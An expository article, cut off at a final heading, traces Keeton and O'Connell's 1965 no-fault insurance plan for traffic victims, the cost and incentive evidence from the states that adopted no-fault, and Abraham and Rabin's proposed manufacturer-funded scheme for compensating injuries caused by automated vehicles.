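# Keeton and O'Connell's no-fault insurance as a model for compensating AI accidents

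## The 1965 plan to pay traffic victims without proof of fault

No-fault compensation is payment for an injury without proof that anyone was negligent or that a product was defective. The best-known American proposal for it came in 1965, when law professors Robert Keeton of Harvard and Jeffrey O'Connell of the University of Illinois published *Basic Protection for the Traffic Victim*, a book that included a draft statute. They proposed that crash victims collect from an insurer no matter who caused the crash, and give up part of their right to sue in exchange. American states began passing similar laws in the 1970s, and O'Connell went on to propose similar schemes for product and medical injuries. Legal scholars have since adapted the idea to automated vehicles and other AI systems. The schemes differ in who pays, what event triggers payment and what right to sue the victim loses.

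### How a crash victim collected in 1965

Crashes fell under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. A victim normally had to prove negligence, meaning that the other driver had failed to take reasonable care. In most states, the victim's own carelessness defeated the claim. A successful claimant could recover economic loss (loss with a market price, chiefly medical bills and lost wages) and money for pain and suffering. The payment usually came from the other driver's liability insurance, which pays people the policyholder is legally required to compensate. Only Massachusetts, New York and North Carolina required drivers to carry it. Few claims reached trial, and the victim or the victim's lawyer instead negotiated a single lump sum with the other driver's insurer.

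Time magazine put the toll of traffic accidents in 1966 at 4 million injured and 53,000 killed. In *The Basic Protection Plan*, a 1966 summary of their book for actuaries, Keeton and O'Connell made five complaints about how the system treated victims. Many got nothing, or less than their economic loss, because they could not prove what had happened or because the driver had fled or had no insurance and no assets. Payment was slow, often by years in the big cities. Insurers overpaid small claims to be rid of them and fought large ones, so the worst injured recovered the smallest share of their losses. Arguments over split-second mistakes used up premiums. And the rules tempted drivers and victims to exaggerate or lie.

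Keeton (1968), in *Basic Protection and the Future of Negligence Law*, gave figures for the waste. Motorists paid $2.20 in liability premiums for every dollar that reached an injured person. About 62% of the injury claims that insurers paid were for less than $500, and 89% were for less than $2,000. Fighting a $400 claim in court cost several times that amount, so insurers commonly settled even when they thought their driver was blameless. But a pedestrian hit on the sidewalk by a driver who had an unforeseeable heart attack had no claim, because nobody had been negligent. Keeton thought the trouble lay mostly in the many small and medium-sized claims, and the plan follows from that view.

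A committee of lawyers and judges had reached similar conclusions a generation earlier. In 1932 it reported to Columbia University on a two-year study of car accidents and proposed what became known as the Columbia Plan. Its model was workers' compensation, the state schemes under which injured employees receive set benefits without proving their employer at fault. *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*, by the study's director, Shippen Lewis, reported that 96% of permanently disabled victims got some payment when the motorist had insurance, compared with 21% when the motorist had none. The committee wanted compulsory insurance, a schedule of benefits and an administrative board in place of juries. No state adopted the plan, which the committee estimated would cost up to 161% of existing liability premiums in Massachusetts if benefits matched New York's generous workers'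 compensation scale.

Under the Columbia Plan, a car owner hurt in a collision would have collected from the other car's insurer because, as Lewis explained, a law forcing owners to buy accident insurance for their own protection would probably have been unconstitutional. Keeton and O'Connell, by contrast, proposed requiring owners to buy such insurance.

### The terms of the plan

The plan would have required every car owner to buy a new policy, called basic protection insurance, before registering a car. It was mainly first-party insurance, which pays the policyholder's own losses and often those of passengers. An injured driver would claim on the policy covering his own car, a passenger on the host's policy, and a pedestrian on the policy of the car that struck him. If the driver had fled or the car had no insurance, an assigned claims plan would pay the same benefits. The draft statute,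 printed in the Harvard Journal on Legislation (1965), covered any accidental injury "arising out of the ownership, maintenance, or use of a motor vehicle". It excluded, among others, people who got hurt on purpose and, with some exceptions, people hurt while using a car they had wrongfully taken.

The insurer would pay economic loss up to $10,000 a person and $100,000 an accident, with at most $750 a month for lost work. Consumer prices have risen a little over tenfold since 1965, so today the limit per person would be somewhat more than $100,000 and the monthly cap somewhat more than $7,500. Lost work included the cost of hiring someone to do what an injured housewife had done unpaid. The insurer would pay monthly as losses occurred. Under the draft, it would owe interest at 6% a year if it did not pay within 30 days of receiving reasonable proof of a loss. Courts could order a lump sum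 only for small remaining claims or where medical evidence showed that closing the case would help the patient recover.

To keep costs down, the plan had the insurer subtract three amounts from each payment. The first was whatever the victim was due from other sources, such as sick pay or Blue Cross health insurance, but not life insurance or gifts. The second was a deductible of $100 (a little over $1,000 now) or 10% of the lost work income, whichever was greater. The $100 minimum removed claims too small to be worth processing, and the 10% gave people a reason to go back to work. Finally, because the benefits would probably be free of income tax, the insurer subtracted 15% of lost income, or less if the claimant proved a smaller tax saving.

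Keeton and O'Connell gave the example of a worker who loses $500 in gross wages in the third month of disability. The insurer subtracts $75 for tax and $50 for the deductible and pays $375, a little under 90% of take-home pay. The $100 minimum deductible makes payments uneven in the first months. If wages are the only loss, the worker receives $325 in the first month, $425 in the second and $375 in the third.

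In return, victims lost part of their tort claim. Anyone covered by the new insurance was exempt from liability for the first $5,000 of damages for pain and suffering and the first $10,000 of other damages, or somewhat over $50,000 and $100,000 in today's money. A victim whose damages fell below both figures could sue only for the $100 deductible, and Keeton expected few people to do so. A victim whose damages exceeded either figure could sue for the excess but still had to prove negligence.

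In a hypothetical case, a careless driver injures a blameless one, who has $6,000 in medical bills, loses $8,000 in wages over 16 months and could persuade a jury to award $12,000 for pain. The victim has no other insurance. The tax offset and the deductible reduce the wage claim to $6,000. Adding the medical bills brings the total to $12,000, but the insurer pays only up to its $10,000 limit.

| | Full damages | Paid by the victim's own insurer | Still recoverable in tort |
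|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and wages | $14,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Pain and suffering | $12,000 | nothing | $7,000 |
| Total | $26,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Under the plan, this victim receives $5,000 less than for a complete win under the old law, and the whole difference is for pain and suffering. But if there were no witnesses and nobody could prove the other driver careless, the victim would have received nothing under the old law and would still receive $10,000 under the plan.

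Policyholders could buy extra cover. Every insurer had to offer a pain and inconvenience benefit of $100 to $500 for each month the injured person could not work, and could also offer $100,000 of catastrophe cover on top of the basic limit. The original plan did not cover damage to cars, because most owners already had collision insurance that paid regardless of fault.

Like workers' compensation, Keeton and O'Connell's plan would pay victims regardless of fault, but it kept much more of the existing system. It would reimburse only actual losses, rather than pay a fixed amount for a particular injury, such as a lost finger or a broken leg. The same private companies would sell the insurance in the same way, and the ordinary courts would settle disputes instead of a special board, with a jury for claims of at least $5,000. Workers' compensation is also generally an exclusive remedy, meaning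 that a worker entitled to benefits may not sue the employer for the same injury. Keeton and O'Connell's plan eliminated only small lawsuits and still allowed large ones in a reduced form.

### What it would have cost

Cost had been one of the arguments against the Columbia Plan, so an estimate for Keeton and O'Connell's plan was important. The consulting actuary Frank Harwayne (1966) made one for New York in *Insurance Cost of Automobile Basic Protection Plan*. He started with the $59.62 a year that insurers there spent on claims for each insured car. He added 25% for the victims who would claim once they no longer had to prove fault, and half of the claimants' lawyers' fees, which the plan charged to insurers. Then he subtracted the deductible, the tax offset and the state's disability benefits. The result was $52.98, or 89% of the existing cost.

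That figure still included payment for pain and suffering, because it was based on liability claims. When Harwayne instead used average costs from workers' compensation cases involving cars, which include no payment for pain, the estimate fell to $45.24, or 76%. Both percentages are based on a limit of $20,000 an accident, as in the liability policies of the day. With the plan's own limit of $100,000, they rose to 98% and 85%. Harwayne preferred the 85% figure as a measure of basic protection alone, which implied a saving of 15%, or about $88 million a year for New York motorists.

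His fellow actuaries doubted his data more than his arithmetic. Richard Wolfrum, an insurance-company actuary, pointed out that insurers kept no records of how long crash victims were disabled, what they earned or how many dependants the dead left. Workers' compensation cases were a poor substitute because they came mainly from trucks, taxis and salesmen's cars, while nearly half the people in a small sample of Wolfrum's own company's claims were housewives, children, students, pensioners and others outside that system. Harwayne had also produced less cautious estimates of 79% and 66%, and conceded in his *Author's Review of Discussion* that some of the values behind them lacked an adequate actuarial basis.

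Even so, Wolfrum had no doubt that basic protection would cost less than liability insurance, and he suspected that Harwayne had set the price too high. But he objected that the saving came mostly from paying victims less. He guessed that the same cuts would reduce the cost of liability insurance by 75%. A motorist who wanted full protection would also have to buy back several kinds of missing cover, including liability cover for lawsuits above the exemptions, which would reduce the saving.

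Keeton answered that critics who said this were ignoring the money saved on lawyers and investigations, and that nuisance settlements and double payment of the same hospital bill hardly deserved to count as benefits. The second point is fair. Harwayne's main estimates don't support the first, because he assumed that each claim would cost as much to handle as before, so his 15% includes no saving on legal work per claim. If the plan had reduced disputes as Keeton and O'Connell expected, that saving would have been added to the 15%, but nobody had measured it.

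Keeton publicly predicted that average premiums would fall by 15 to 25%, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Insurance Firms Propose 'No-Fault' Driver's Policy*. A spokesman for Massachusetts mutual insurers said the companies' own studies also indicated about 25%. The insurers' figure makes the prediction more credible because much of the industry opposed the plan, but both figures were forecasts about a kind of insurance that nobody had yet sold.

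### The objections

The most thorough attack came from a law professor and a Chicago trial lawyer, Sargent and Corboy (1969), in *The Basic Protection Plan*. They called the scheme a stripped-down Columbia Plan and argued that it duplicated insurance people already had, since 82% of civilians held some form of private health cover. In their example, a drunk driver hits a union member who has given up pay rises in exchange for five weeks of sick leave and a $2,000 health policy. The union member misses five weeks of work, and his bills stay under $2,000. The driver can collect benefits under the plan if he has no health insurance, but the union member's car insurer owes him nothing because his other benefits have covered the loss. He also cannot sue the driver, because the plan exempts the driver from such a claim.

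Keeton's reply was about price. A man with good sick pay and health cover is a cheap person to insure under this plan, so his premium should be lower, and the bill put to the Massachusetts legislature for 1968 told insurers to rate policies that way. Nor does anyone expect to collect twice on a house fire. As a matter of principle I find no gap in this, but

 it puts a heavy load on the pricing. Wolfrum thought that premiums within one state might come to vary by more than 50 to 1, since a policy's cost would now depend on the income, family size and other insurance of the people likely to be in the car. Harwayne considered that an exaggeration and put the existing spread at about 10 to 1.

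The other main objection was that the plan paid careless drivers. Sargent and Corboy gave the examples of drunks, addicts and criminals who crash while fleeing the police, and said innocent victims would pay for their benefits. Keeton found this odd coming from defenders of liability insurance, which exists to protect wrongdoers from having to pay for their own wrongs. The Massachusetts bill did let motorists buy a cheaper policy that excluded anyone hurt through his own drunk driving, racing or knowingly using a car without permission. Insurers could also keep charging bad drivers more, because the rules for paying benefits and setting premiums could differ.

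Keeton doubted that the plan would make drivers less careful. He thought that anyone undeterred by injury, fines or the loss of a licence was unlikely to slow down for fear of losing an insurance claim. Neither he nor his critics offered data. He did see one new incentive for safety, because an insurer that compensates the people inside the car it covers has a reason to care about seat belts and collapsible steering wheels.

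The same logic also favors drivers who mainly harm others. Wolfrum joked that the ideal customer would be a driver who "carefully goes around hitting only other people's automobiles" in a two-seater sports car. Trucks were a serious case, because they injure people in other vehicles far more than their own occupants, and under first-party insurance the other vehicles' insurers would pay. Keeton's remedy was a special rule in the Massachusetts bill requiring truck premiums to reflect the harm trucks do to others. The rule would restore a cost that liability insurance had placed on the truck's insurer.

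Sargent and Corboy also raised two smaller objections about people whom the plan served badly. Under the plan, a victim awarded $5,100 for pain and suffering would have received $100, and one awarded $4,900 would have received nothing. They asked how pain could be too vague to measure below $5,000 but measurable above it. Keeton defended the cut-off more on the grounds that small claims are expensive to argue over, and for that purpose a cut-off makes sense wherever it is set. It is harder to answer their objection that unemployed victims would have had no wages for the plan to replace, while tort would have paid them for lost earning capacity. Keeton came closest to answering it by saying that people with low earnings would pay lower premiums.

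Richard Upton (1966), a practising lawyer who reviewed *Basic Protection for the Traffic Victim*, predicted that a plan like it was bound to pass eventually and wondered which state would try it first. The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed a bill to adopt the plan by a large majority in August 1967, but the Senate defeated it weeks later after lawyers in the state lobbied against it. By 1968 the American Insurance Association, whose members wrote more than a third of the country's private car policies, was proposing its own no-fault plan, with savings of up to 45% and almost no ceiling on benefits. O'Connell told The Harvard Crimson that he expected several states to have no-fault insurance within a few years, with Massachusetts probably among the first.

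## What happened when American states adopted no-fault insurance

Massachusetts was the first state to adopt no-fault. Its law took effect in January 1971 and made a driver's own insurer pay up to $2,000 in medical bills and lost wages after a crash, no matter who had caused it. In exchange, the victim could sue for pain and suffering only if the medical bills came to more than $500 or the injury was on a short list of serious ones, such as fractures. *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo 1984), a study for the US Department of Transportation, lists fifteen more states that introduced no-fault by 1976. Details varied, but in general the victim's own insurer paid for any injury in a car crash, and people with lesser injuries could no longer sue for pain and suffering.

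PropertyCasualty360's *A (truncated) history of no-fault auto insurance* (2023) puts the peak number of no-fault states at 26, which seems to include the "add-on" states. Those states provided for no-fault benefits but let everyone keep the right to sue, so they lacked the limits on lawsuits that were supposed to pay for the benefits.

Four of the sixteen states dropped their no-fault laws for good: Nevada around 1980, Georgia in 1991, Connecticut soon afterwards and Colorado in 2003. Pennsylvania dropped its law in 1984 and returned to no-fault in 1990, according to a table of state laws in Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2003). The other twelve match the list in PropertyCasualty360 (2025): Florida, Hawaii, Kansas, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and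 Utah. The count still appears to be twelve at the end of 2026.

Florida is the state most likely to change its no-fault law. The law lapsed on October 1, 2007, an expiry date legislators had set four years earlier, and they passed a bill to revive it four days later, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. In 2021 the legislature voted for repeal, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed the bill. The latest Senate repeal bill died in committee on March 13, 2026 (LegiScan, *FL S0522*, 2026), and the House version died the same day. Several Florida law firms and insurance agencies nevertheless suggested online that the law had been repealed, and Carrier Management (2026) reported that an AI-assisted Google answer gave July 1, 2026, as the date of repeal. Florida drivers must still carry $10,000 of no-fault coverage, the figure Keeton and O'Connell chose in 1965, when it was worth about ten times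 as much.

### Thresholds and medical bills

Keeton and O'Connell's 1965 plan would have subtracted $5,000 from every claim for pain and suffering. Most states instead set a tort threshold, a level of medical cost or severity of injury above which a victim could still sue. A victim who crossed it could claim the full amount, including the $5,000 that the plan would have subtracted.

A low dollar threshold therefore encourages victims to run up medical bills. Insurers commonly settle pain and suffering claims at some multiple of the medical bills. Suppose that multiple is two and the threshold is $2,000. The table shows what a blameless victim could then collect for pain and suffering.

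| Medical bills | Value of the pain claim | Paid with a $2,000 threshold | Paid with a $5,000 deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | $3,800 | nothing | nothing |
| $2,050 | $4,100 | $4,100 | nothing |
| $3,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

If a victim with $1,900 in bills sees a physiotherapist once more, for $150, the victim gains a claim worth $4,100, and the victim's own insurer pays for the visit. Under the 1965 plan, the extra visit would have gained the victim nothing. Some incentive to seek extra treatment would have remained, since each dollar of treatment beyond $2,500 would have added two dollars to the claim, but no small bill could have produced a large payment. Dollar thresholds also weaken with inflation unless legislators keep raising them. The $500 threshold that Massachusetts chose in 1971 would be about $4,000 today.

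Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, have reached different conclusions about how many people padded their bills to meet the thresholds for suing. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, used insurance claims from several states to estimate the thresholds' effects. Modest thresholds cut the number of successful tort claimants by half, and the strictest might have excluded nine-tenths of potential claimants. Hammitt and Rolph found little evidence of padding.

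Eleven years later, Carroll, Abrahamse and Vaiana (1996), in *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?*, estimated that 34 to 40% of the medical costs submitted to car insurers nationwide were excess. Excess costs included those from staged crashes, invented injuries and inflated bills for real injuries. The researchers couldn't identify individual false claims, so they compared each state's ratio of claims for soft injuries (sprains and strains) to claims for hard injuries, such as fractures, which are difficult to fake. Their baseline was the ratio in Michigan and New York, where the law listed the injuries that qualified for pain and suffering compensation and a sprain rarely did. They treated soft-injury claims above that ratio as a sign of invented injuries.

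Ten of the eleven states with dollar thresholds were above the baseline, but so were 35 of the 36 tort states, and tort states had the eighteen highest ratios in the country. The 34 to 40% figure therefore mostly reflects ordinary tort law, and dollar thresholds seem to have reduced the problem without eliminating it. The method also assumes that real crashes produce sprains and fractures in about the same proportion everywhere, which nobody can check from claims data alone.

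The evidence from Hawaii is more direct. In New York, most soft-injury claims involved small bills, and very few exceeded Hawaii's threshold. In Hawaii, the number of claims fell at first as the bills got larger, then rose and peaked just past the threshold. It's hard to think of a medical reason for a peak there.

Hammitt and Rolph may have missed this because they looked too early. A companion article from the same year used claims from 1977, when most of the laws were only a few years old. Carroll and colleagues used data from 1988, by which time patients, doctors and lawyers had had more than a decade to learn where the threshold was. The main result from 1985 is also compatible with the later one, because a threshold can keep half of all claimants out of court and still give some of the rest an incentive to cross it.

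Carroll and colleagues thought that verbal thresholds, which list injuries instead of setting a dollar figure, removed the incentive to exaggerate soft injuries. But New York's list used to include any injury that kept the victim from normal activities for 90 of the first 180 days after the crash. A bad sprain might qualify. Legislators removed that category in May 2026, according to Barclay Damon's *NYS Enacts Sweeping Auto Insurance Reforms Impacting Motor Vehicle Accident Claims* (2026). The state's trial lawyers lobbied against the changes, and Uber spent nearly $10 million pushing for them, as Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Concede on Climate Law Delay, Insurance Cap* reported.

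### Why costs rose

No-fault's backers had promised lower premiums. In RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2010), James Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll checked that promise by using several sources of data on premiums and claims to compare no-fault and tort states over time. Injury costs were 12% higher under no-fault than under tort in 1987 and 73% higher in 2004, according to Insurance Journal.

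Medical costs were the main cause. Excess claiming contributed, and no-fault states also came to resemble tort states in how often people sued and how much they collected for pain. Anderson believed that people with no-fault coverage tended to use more specialized treatment, but said nobody yet knew exactly why medical costs had grown so fast.

The 73% is hard to interpret because RAND's study didn't measure how much of the costs had shifted between car insurers and health insurers. If a crash victim has a $10,000 hospital bill, the car insurer usually pays it in a no-fault state. In a tort state the health insurer usually pays first, as the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Medical Costs of No-fault Automobile Insurance* explains. Car insurance therefore looks $10,000 more expensive in the no-fault state, even though the hospital provided the same care at the same price. Some part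 of the 73% must come from this difference in which insurer pays.

After Colorado repealed no-fault, car insurers' injury costs fell. The Insurance Research Council, an industry body, found that injury payments per insured vehicle rose from between $209 and $226 in the late 1990s to $306 in 2002, then dropped to $223 in 2004, the first full year without no-fault. Insurance Journal (2008) reported this as evidence that repeal had reduced claims costs. Heaton and Helland (2019), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?*, studied the patients whom the change had moved to ordinary health insurance. Their injuries were much like those of earlier patients, yet the use of medical procedures rose by 5 to 10% and billed charges rose by 5%. So a good part of motorists' savings probably came from shifting medical costs to other payers. The result also counts against the idea that patients get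 more treatment simply because a car insurer is paying.

Prices may matter as well as the amount of treatment. Insurance Journal (2010) reported on another Insurance Research Council study, which found that average hospital charges for car injuries were much lower in Maryland than in most other states. Maryland's regulation of hospital payments had removed nearly all cost shifting between insurers. Hospitals elsewhere apparently charge car insurers extra to make up for lower payments from other insurers, which raises costs more in a system that sends more hospital bills to car insurers.

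Insurers have defended the original idea by blaming how states carried it out. NAMIC, an association of mutual insurance companies, argued that too many states had adopted lawsuit restrictions too weak to offset the cost of no-fault benefits. That argument fits states with low dollar thresholds but not Michigan, which had one of the strictest limits on lawsuits and some of the highest costs.

### Michigan's unlimited benefits

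Michigan's law, in force since 1973, required every car insurer to pay a crash victim's medical costs without limit, for life if necessary. By 2010 no other state required this. A car insurance policy could pay for decades of home nursing for someone paralysed in a crash.

Heaton (2010), in *Reducing Michigan Auto Insurance Rates*, attributed the state's high premiums to the cost of its injury claims. Premiums averaged $928 in 2007, compared with $795 elsewhere. Crashes did not explain the difference, because Michigan had slightly fewer property-damage claims per vehicle than the rest of the country, and the damage tended to be less severe. Using a statistical model, Heaton estimated that Michigan's injury claims would have averaged $12,885 in other states. They actually averaged $20,229, or 57% more. Since injury payments make up about 30% of premiums, this would raise premiums by about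 17%, which was the whole gap.

Michigan's claimants were no more likely than others to see a doctor, but they were 19% more likely to claim for a hospital visit and 25% more likely to claim for emergency care. The cost of no-fault injury benefits per insured vehicle nearly doubled, from $141 in 2000 to $277 in 2006. *Crisis Predicted In No-Fault's Unlimited Coverage* (Daly, 2012) describes a later Insurance Research Council study of almost 1,100 claims, which found that claimed losses grew by an average of 13% a year from 2002 to 2011, a rate that triples them in nine years.

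Carroll and colleagues had used Michigan as their model of honest claiming. Costs soared there even though hardly anyone had a reason to exaggerate a sprain in order to sue. Fixing the threshold therefore solves only part of the problem, because a scheme that pays all medical costs also needs some control over prices and treatment. The 1965 plan's $10,000 limit was a crude control of this kind.

By 2019 Michigan had the most expensive car insurance in the country, and its legislature stopped guaranteeing unlimited medical cover. Since July 2020 most drivers have been able to choose cover of $250,000 or $500,000 instead, and some people with Medicare or Medicaid can choose less or none. In July 2021 the state began to limit what medical providers could charge car insurers, mostly by reference to Medicare's rates. For services that Medicare doesn't price, including much long-term care at home,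 the law cut payment to 55% of what the provider had charged in January 2019.

These changes lower what car insurers pay, but the most severely injured people depend on the services that the fee limits cut hardest. In *Andary v. USAA* (2023), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the limits did not apply to people hurt before the law took effect in June 2019, whose policies had promised lifetime care. For people hurt since then, costs above the chosen coverage limit fall on health insurers, Medicaid, the victims or a driver they can sue. Lower premiums are therefore a poor measure of whether the reform saved money overall, for the same reason as in Colorado.

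### Convergence with tort, and the "choice" plans

In *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (2012), the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom argued that the usual explanations for no-fault's failure to spread, chiefly rising premiums, were incomplete. Drawing on congressional testimony and thousands of press and journal accounts, she saw a pattern of very different legal systems growing more alike over time.

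Several facts support her. By 1997, 45 states had made insurance compulsory, up from three in the 1960s, and in nearly all of them a victim's own carelessness now reduced the award instead of defeating the claim. Tort had come to pay more victims without Keeton and O'Connell's plan. Meanwhile, no-fault schemes developed some of tort's problems. Engstrom (2015), in *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, described claims returning to the courts, longer waits for decisions and more lawyers within the schemes. This convergence of the two systems explains well why no-fault stopped looking worth the trouble, but not why it became so much more expensive, so her account adds to RAND's without replacing it.

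O'Connell kept looking for a version that voters would accept. Under "choice" no-fault, first proposed in 1986, each driver decides whether to keep the right to sue or give it up for a lower premium. Kentucky, New Jersey and Pennsylvania offer such a choice. Collisions between the two kinds of driver are difficult to handle. *How Would a "Choice" Auto Insurance Plan Affect the Insurance Costs* (Dixon, 2004) analyses a version in which a driver who has given up the right neither collects nor owes damages for pain and suffering. If he hits a driver who has kept the right, that driver collects from her own insurer, under special cover bought for the purpose, to the extent that he was at fault.

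Dixon projected that drivers in tort states who switched would pay 54% less for injury cover and 22% less overall, while those who stayed would pay no more than before. Two bills in Congress would have introduced a choice plan nationally in 1999, but neither became law. Consumer Watchdog, which campaigns against no-fault, had attacked an earlier RAND report for relying on claims that 34 insurers closed during two weeks in 1987, arguing that such samples contain too many small claims. A bigger weakness in Dixon's projection is its assumption that people would keep claiming as they had in 1997. RAND's own retrospective, six years later, showed how much medical claims can grow under no-fault.

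### Whether no-fault makes driving more dangerous

Keeton and his critics had no data on whether no-fault insurance makes drivers less careful until states adopted it. About 70% of crash victims in no-fault states could not bring a tort claim, according to figures in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. If the threat of a lawsuit keeps drivers careful, we would expect more traffic deaths in those states.

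The economist Elisabeth Landes reported in 1982 that accident rates had risen under no-fault, most in states with the highest thresholds. Her statistical model adjusted for population, density, and differences between states and years. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety replied that she had left out changes in drinking ages, speed limits and motorcycle helmet laws. They reran the analysis with more years of data and found no such increase.

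Gallo used a simpler test, comparing death rates in the four years before and after each of the sixteen laws with the trend in the other 34 states. The difference was about 0.7%, which he took as no measurable effect. But his test could reliably detect only changes larger than about 7%, so it could easily have missed a smaller increase that still amounted to many deaths.

Later economists found effects of about that size. In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) studied every state from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states with bad accident records were more likely to adopt no-fault. They estimated that no-fault raised fatality rates by 5.5 to 9.9%. Before any adjustment, the fatality rate between 1982 and 1994 was about 15% lower in no-fault states, but those states also had less speeding, less drinking and better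 emergency care, among other advantages. The finding therefore depends on how well the model adjusts for such differences.

Cohen and Dehejia noticed a problem in all the earlier work, which was that most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and insurance can itself make drivers less careful. So they compared no-fault states with tort states that also had compulsory insurance, using data from 1970 to 1998, and estimated that no-fault raised deaths by about 6%. An increase of that size across the whole country would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year. When they looked only at the four-year window around each law's passage, when other changes are less likely to distort the comparison, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Other comparisons of the sixteen no-fault states with the rest, from 1967 to 1989, show no rise in fatal accidents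 and no link between no-fault and driver negligence.

The better-controlled studies lean toward a real increase of around 6%, but this finding is not firm because it depends on the choice of years and controls. There is also reason to expect a small effect. Even under the fault system, a careless driver's liability insurer pays the victim's damages, and the driver bears the cost mainly through higher premiums later. A no-fault state can keep this incentive to drive carefully through experience rating, which bases a driver's premium on the cost of past claims that driver caused. Cummins and colleagues recommended a broader version, with much higher premiums for drivers with poor records, to make no-fault safer without repealing it.

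## Abraham and Rabin's plan to make manufacturers pay for automated-vehicle injuries

When a car drives itself, insurers can't charge its owner more for careless driving, and an injured person usually has no careless driver to sue. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Virginia Law Review, 2019), law professors Abraham and Rabin proposed a scheme called Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), in which manufacturers would pay for these injuries through a national fund. Injured people would not have to prove fault.

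The plan covers highly automated vehicles (HAVs), which are those at Levels 4 and 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale. A Level 4 vehicle drives without needing a human to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a person could. Abraham and Rabin call any vehicle below Level 4 a conventional vehicle (CV), even if it can steer and brake itself while a human stands by.

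### Why they expected design-defect law to fail

If no driver was careless, the victim's main claim is against the manufacturer, usually for a design defect. To prove a design defect, the victim normally has to show that a reasonable safer design was available.

Abraham and Rabin thought courts could manage such claims for partly automated cars, though with some difficulty. In one of their examples, a Level 3 car, which drives itself but may ask the human to take over, fails to detect a cyclist against the sky and sun. The cyclist has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have detected him. Experts for both sides must examine the detection software, which may be a trade secret, and argue about what better software was feasible at the time and what new risks it would have brought.

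Abraham and Rabin expected these arguments to become much harder at Levels 4 and 5. The software would keep learning from road data, so a version that brakes for the cyclist might exist a month after the crash, and the parties would dispute whether anyone could have written it before the crash. If manufacturers all ended up with similar software, a plaintiff might have no rival design to point to.

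That last worry may be too pessimistic. Abraham and Rabin concede in a footnote that recordings from the car could make causes easier to find. Engineers could also replay a recording through newer software to see whether that software would have braked. But both sides would still have to pay experts, and that expense makes little sense for someone with $15,000 of injuries. Keeton had made the same complaint about small negligence claims, and defect claims cost far more to prove.

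### What the fund would cover

Congress would enact Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) as a single national law that overrides state rules, because a highly automated vehicle carries the same software and the same risks in every state. Ordinary tort law would apply until about 25% of registered vehicles were highly automated, a figure Abraham and Rabin called a placeholder. They wanted to wait because early crashes would raise unforeseeable problems, and because it seemed unfair to put a new technology under special rules while it caused few of the injuries.

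The fund would pay occupants, pedestrians and cyclists for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of an HAV. That phrase is narrower than the one in the 1965 draft. MER would exclude injuries caused by an owner who neglected maintenance, failed to install updates or tampered with the software. The fund would have to prove the neglect, and the victim could then sue the owner.

A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of an HAV would also get nothing, on the theory that the injury did not arise from the car's operation. This use of causation brings a little fault back into the scheme, though Abraham and Rabin expected such cases to be rare.

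MER would be an exclusive remedy against both the manufacturer and the makers of parts, even if the brakes had plainly failed. If brake claims survived, lawyers would argue in every serious case about whether the brakes or the software caused the crash. The plan makes three exceptions:

- State law would still decide whether victims could seek punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, from a manufacturer or parts maker.
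- Victims could sue outside wrongdoers, such as a hacker, a vandal who drops something from an overpass or, where immunity rules allow, an agency responsible for a badly designed road.
- The fund would not pay if the owner had modified the vehicle in a way that caused the accident.

The benefits are much larger than those of the 1965 plan. The fund would pay medical costs without limit and up to $1 million in lost wages, in instalments. Someone with a listed permanent or long-term injury would also receive up to $500,000 for noneconomic loss, under a schedule modelled on workers' compensation but considerably more generous. The heirs of a person killed would receive up to $1 million, depending on their ages and relationship to the victim. Buyers could pay extra for higher limits, perhaps $10 million. Owners' own insurance would still cover property damage.

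Patients would pay about $25 for each office visit and at most 10% of a hospital bill, up to a low ceiling such as $1,000. Abraham and Rabin kept these copayments small because they reduce the share of the costs that the manufacturer bears. They also thought that higher copayments for providers outside a network might work. But the plan controls medical costs only weakly, given how those costs grew in no-fault states, because it doesn't set medical fees and a patient who has reached the ceiling has no reason to care about the price.

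### One passenger's claim

Suppose an HAV misjudges a bend and hits a concrete barrier. A passenger has an $80,000 hospital bill and 20 office visits at $200 each, loses $60,000 in earnings and is left with a permanently stiff knee. This example assumes $75,000 for the knee because Abraham and Rabin did not write out a schedule of injuries.

| | Amount | Passenger's copayment | Paid by the fund |
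|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital bill | $80,000 | $1,000 | $79,000 |
| Office visits | $4,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| Lost wages | $60,000 | nothing | $60,000 |
| Permanent knee injury | $75,000 | nothing | $75,000 |
| Total | $219,000 | $1,500 | $217,500 |

If a jury would have awarded $150,000 for pain and suffering, the passenger receives $76,500 less from the fund than from a successful lawsuit, before subtracting the lawyer's fee. But to win that lawsuit, the passenger would have to prove a defect in the software. If the knee had healed completely, the fund would probably have paid nothing for pain.

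The passenger would send the claim to the car's insurer, which would pass it to the fund and earn a commission whether or not the fund paid in full. An administrative judge would settle any dispute, from written submissions where possible. A federal court could overturn the judge's decision only if it was arbitrary or contrary to law.

Unlike the 1965 plan, MER would pay first, ahead of sick leave and health insurance. If a health insurer had already paid the hospital, it could recover the money from the fund, so manufacturers would bear the cost. This would also avoid the cost shifting seen in Michigan and Colorado.

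### Why the manufacturer pays

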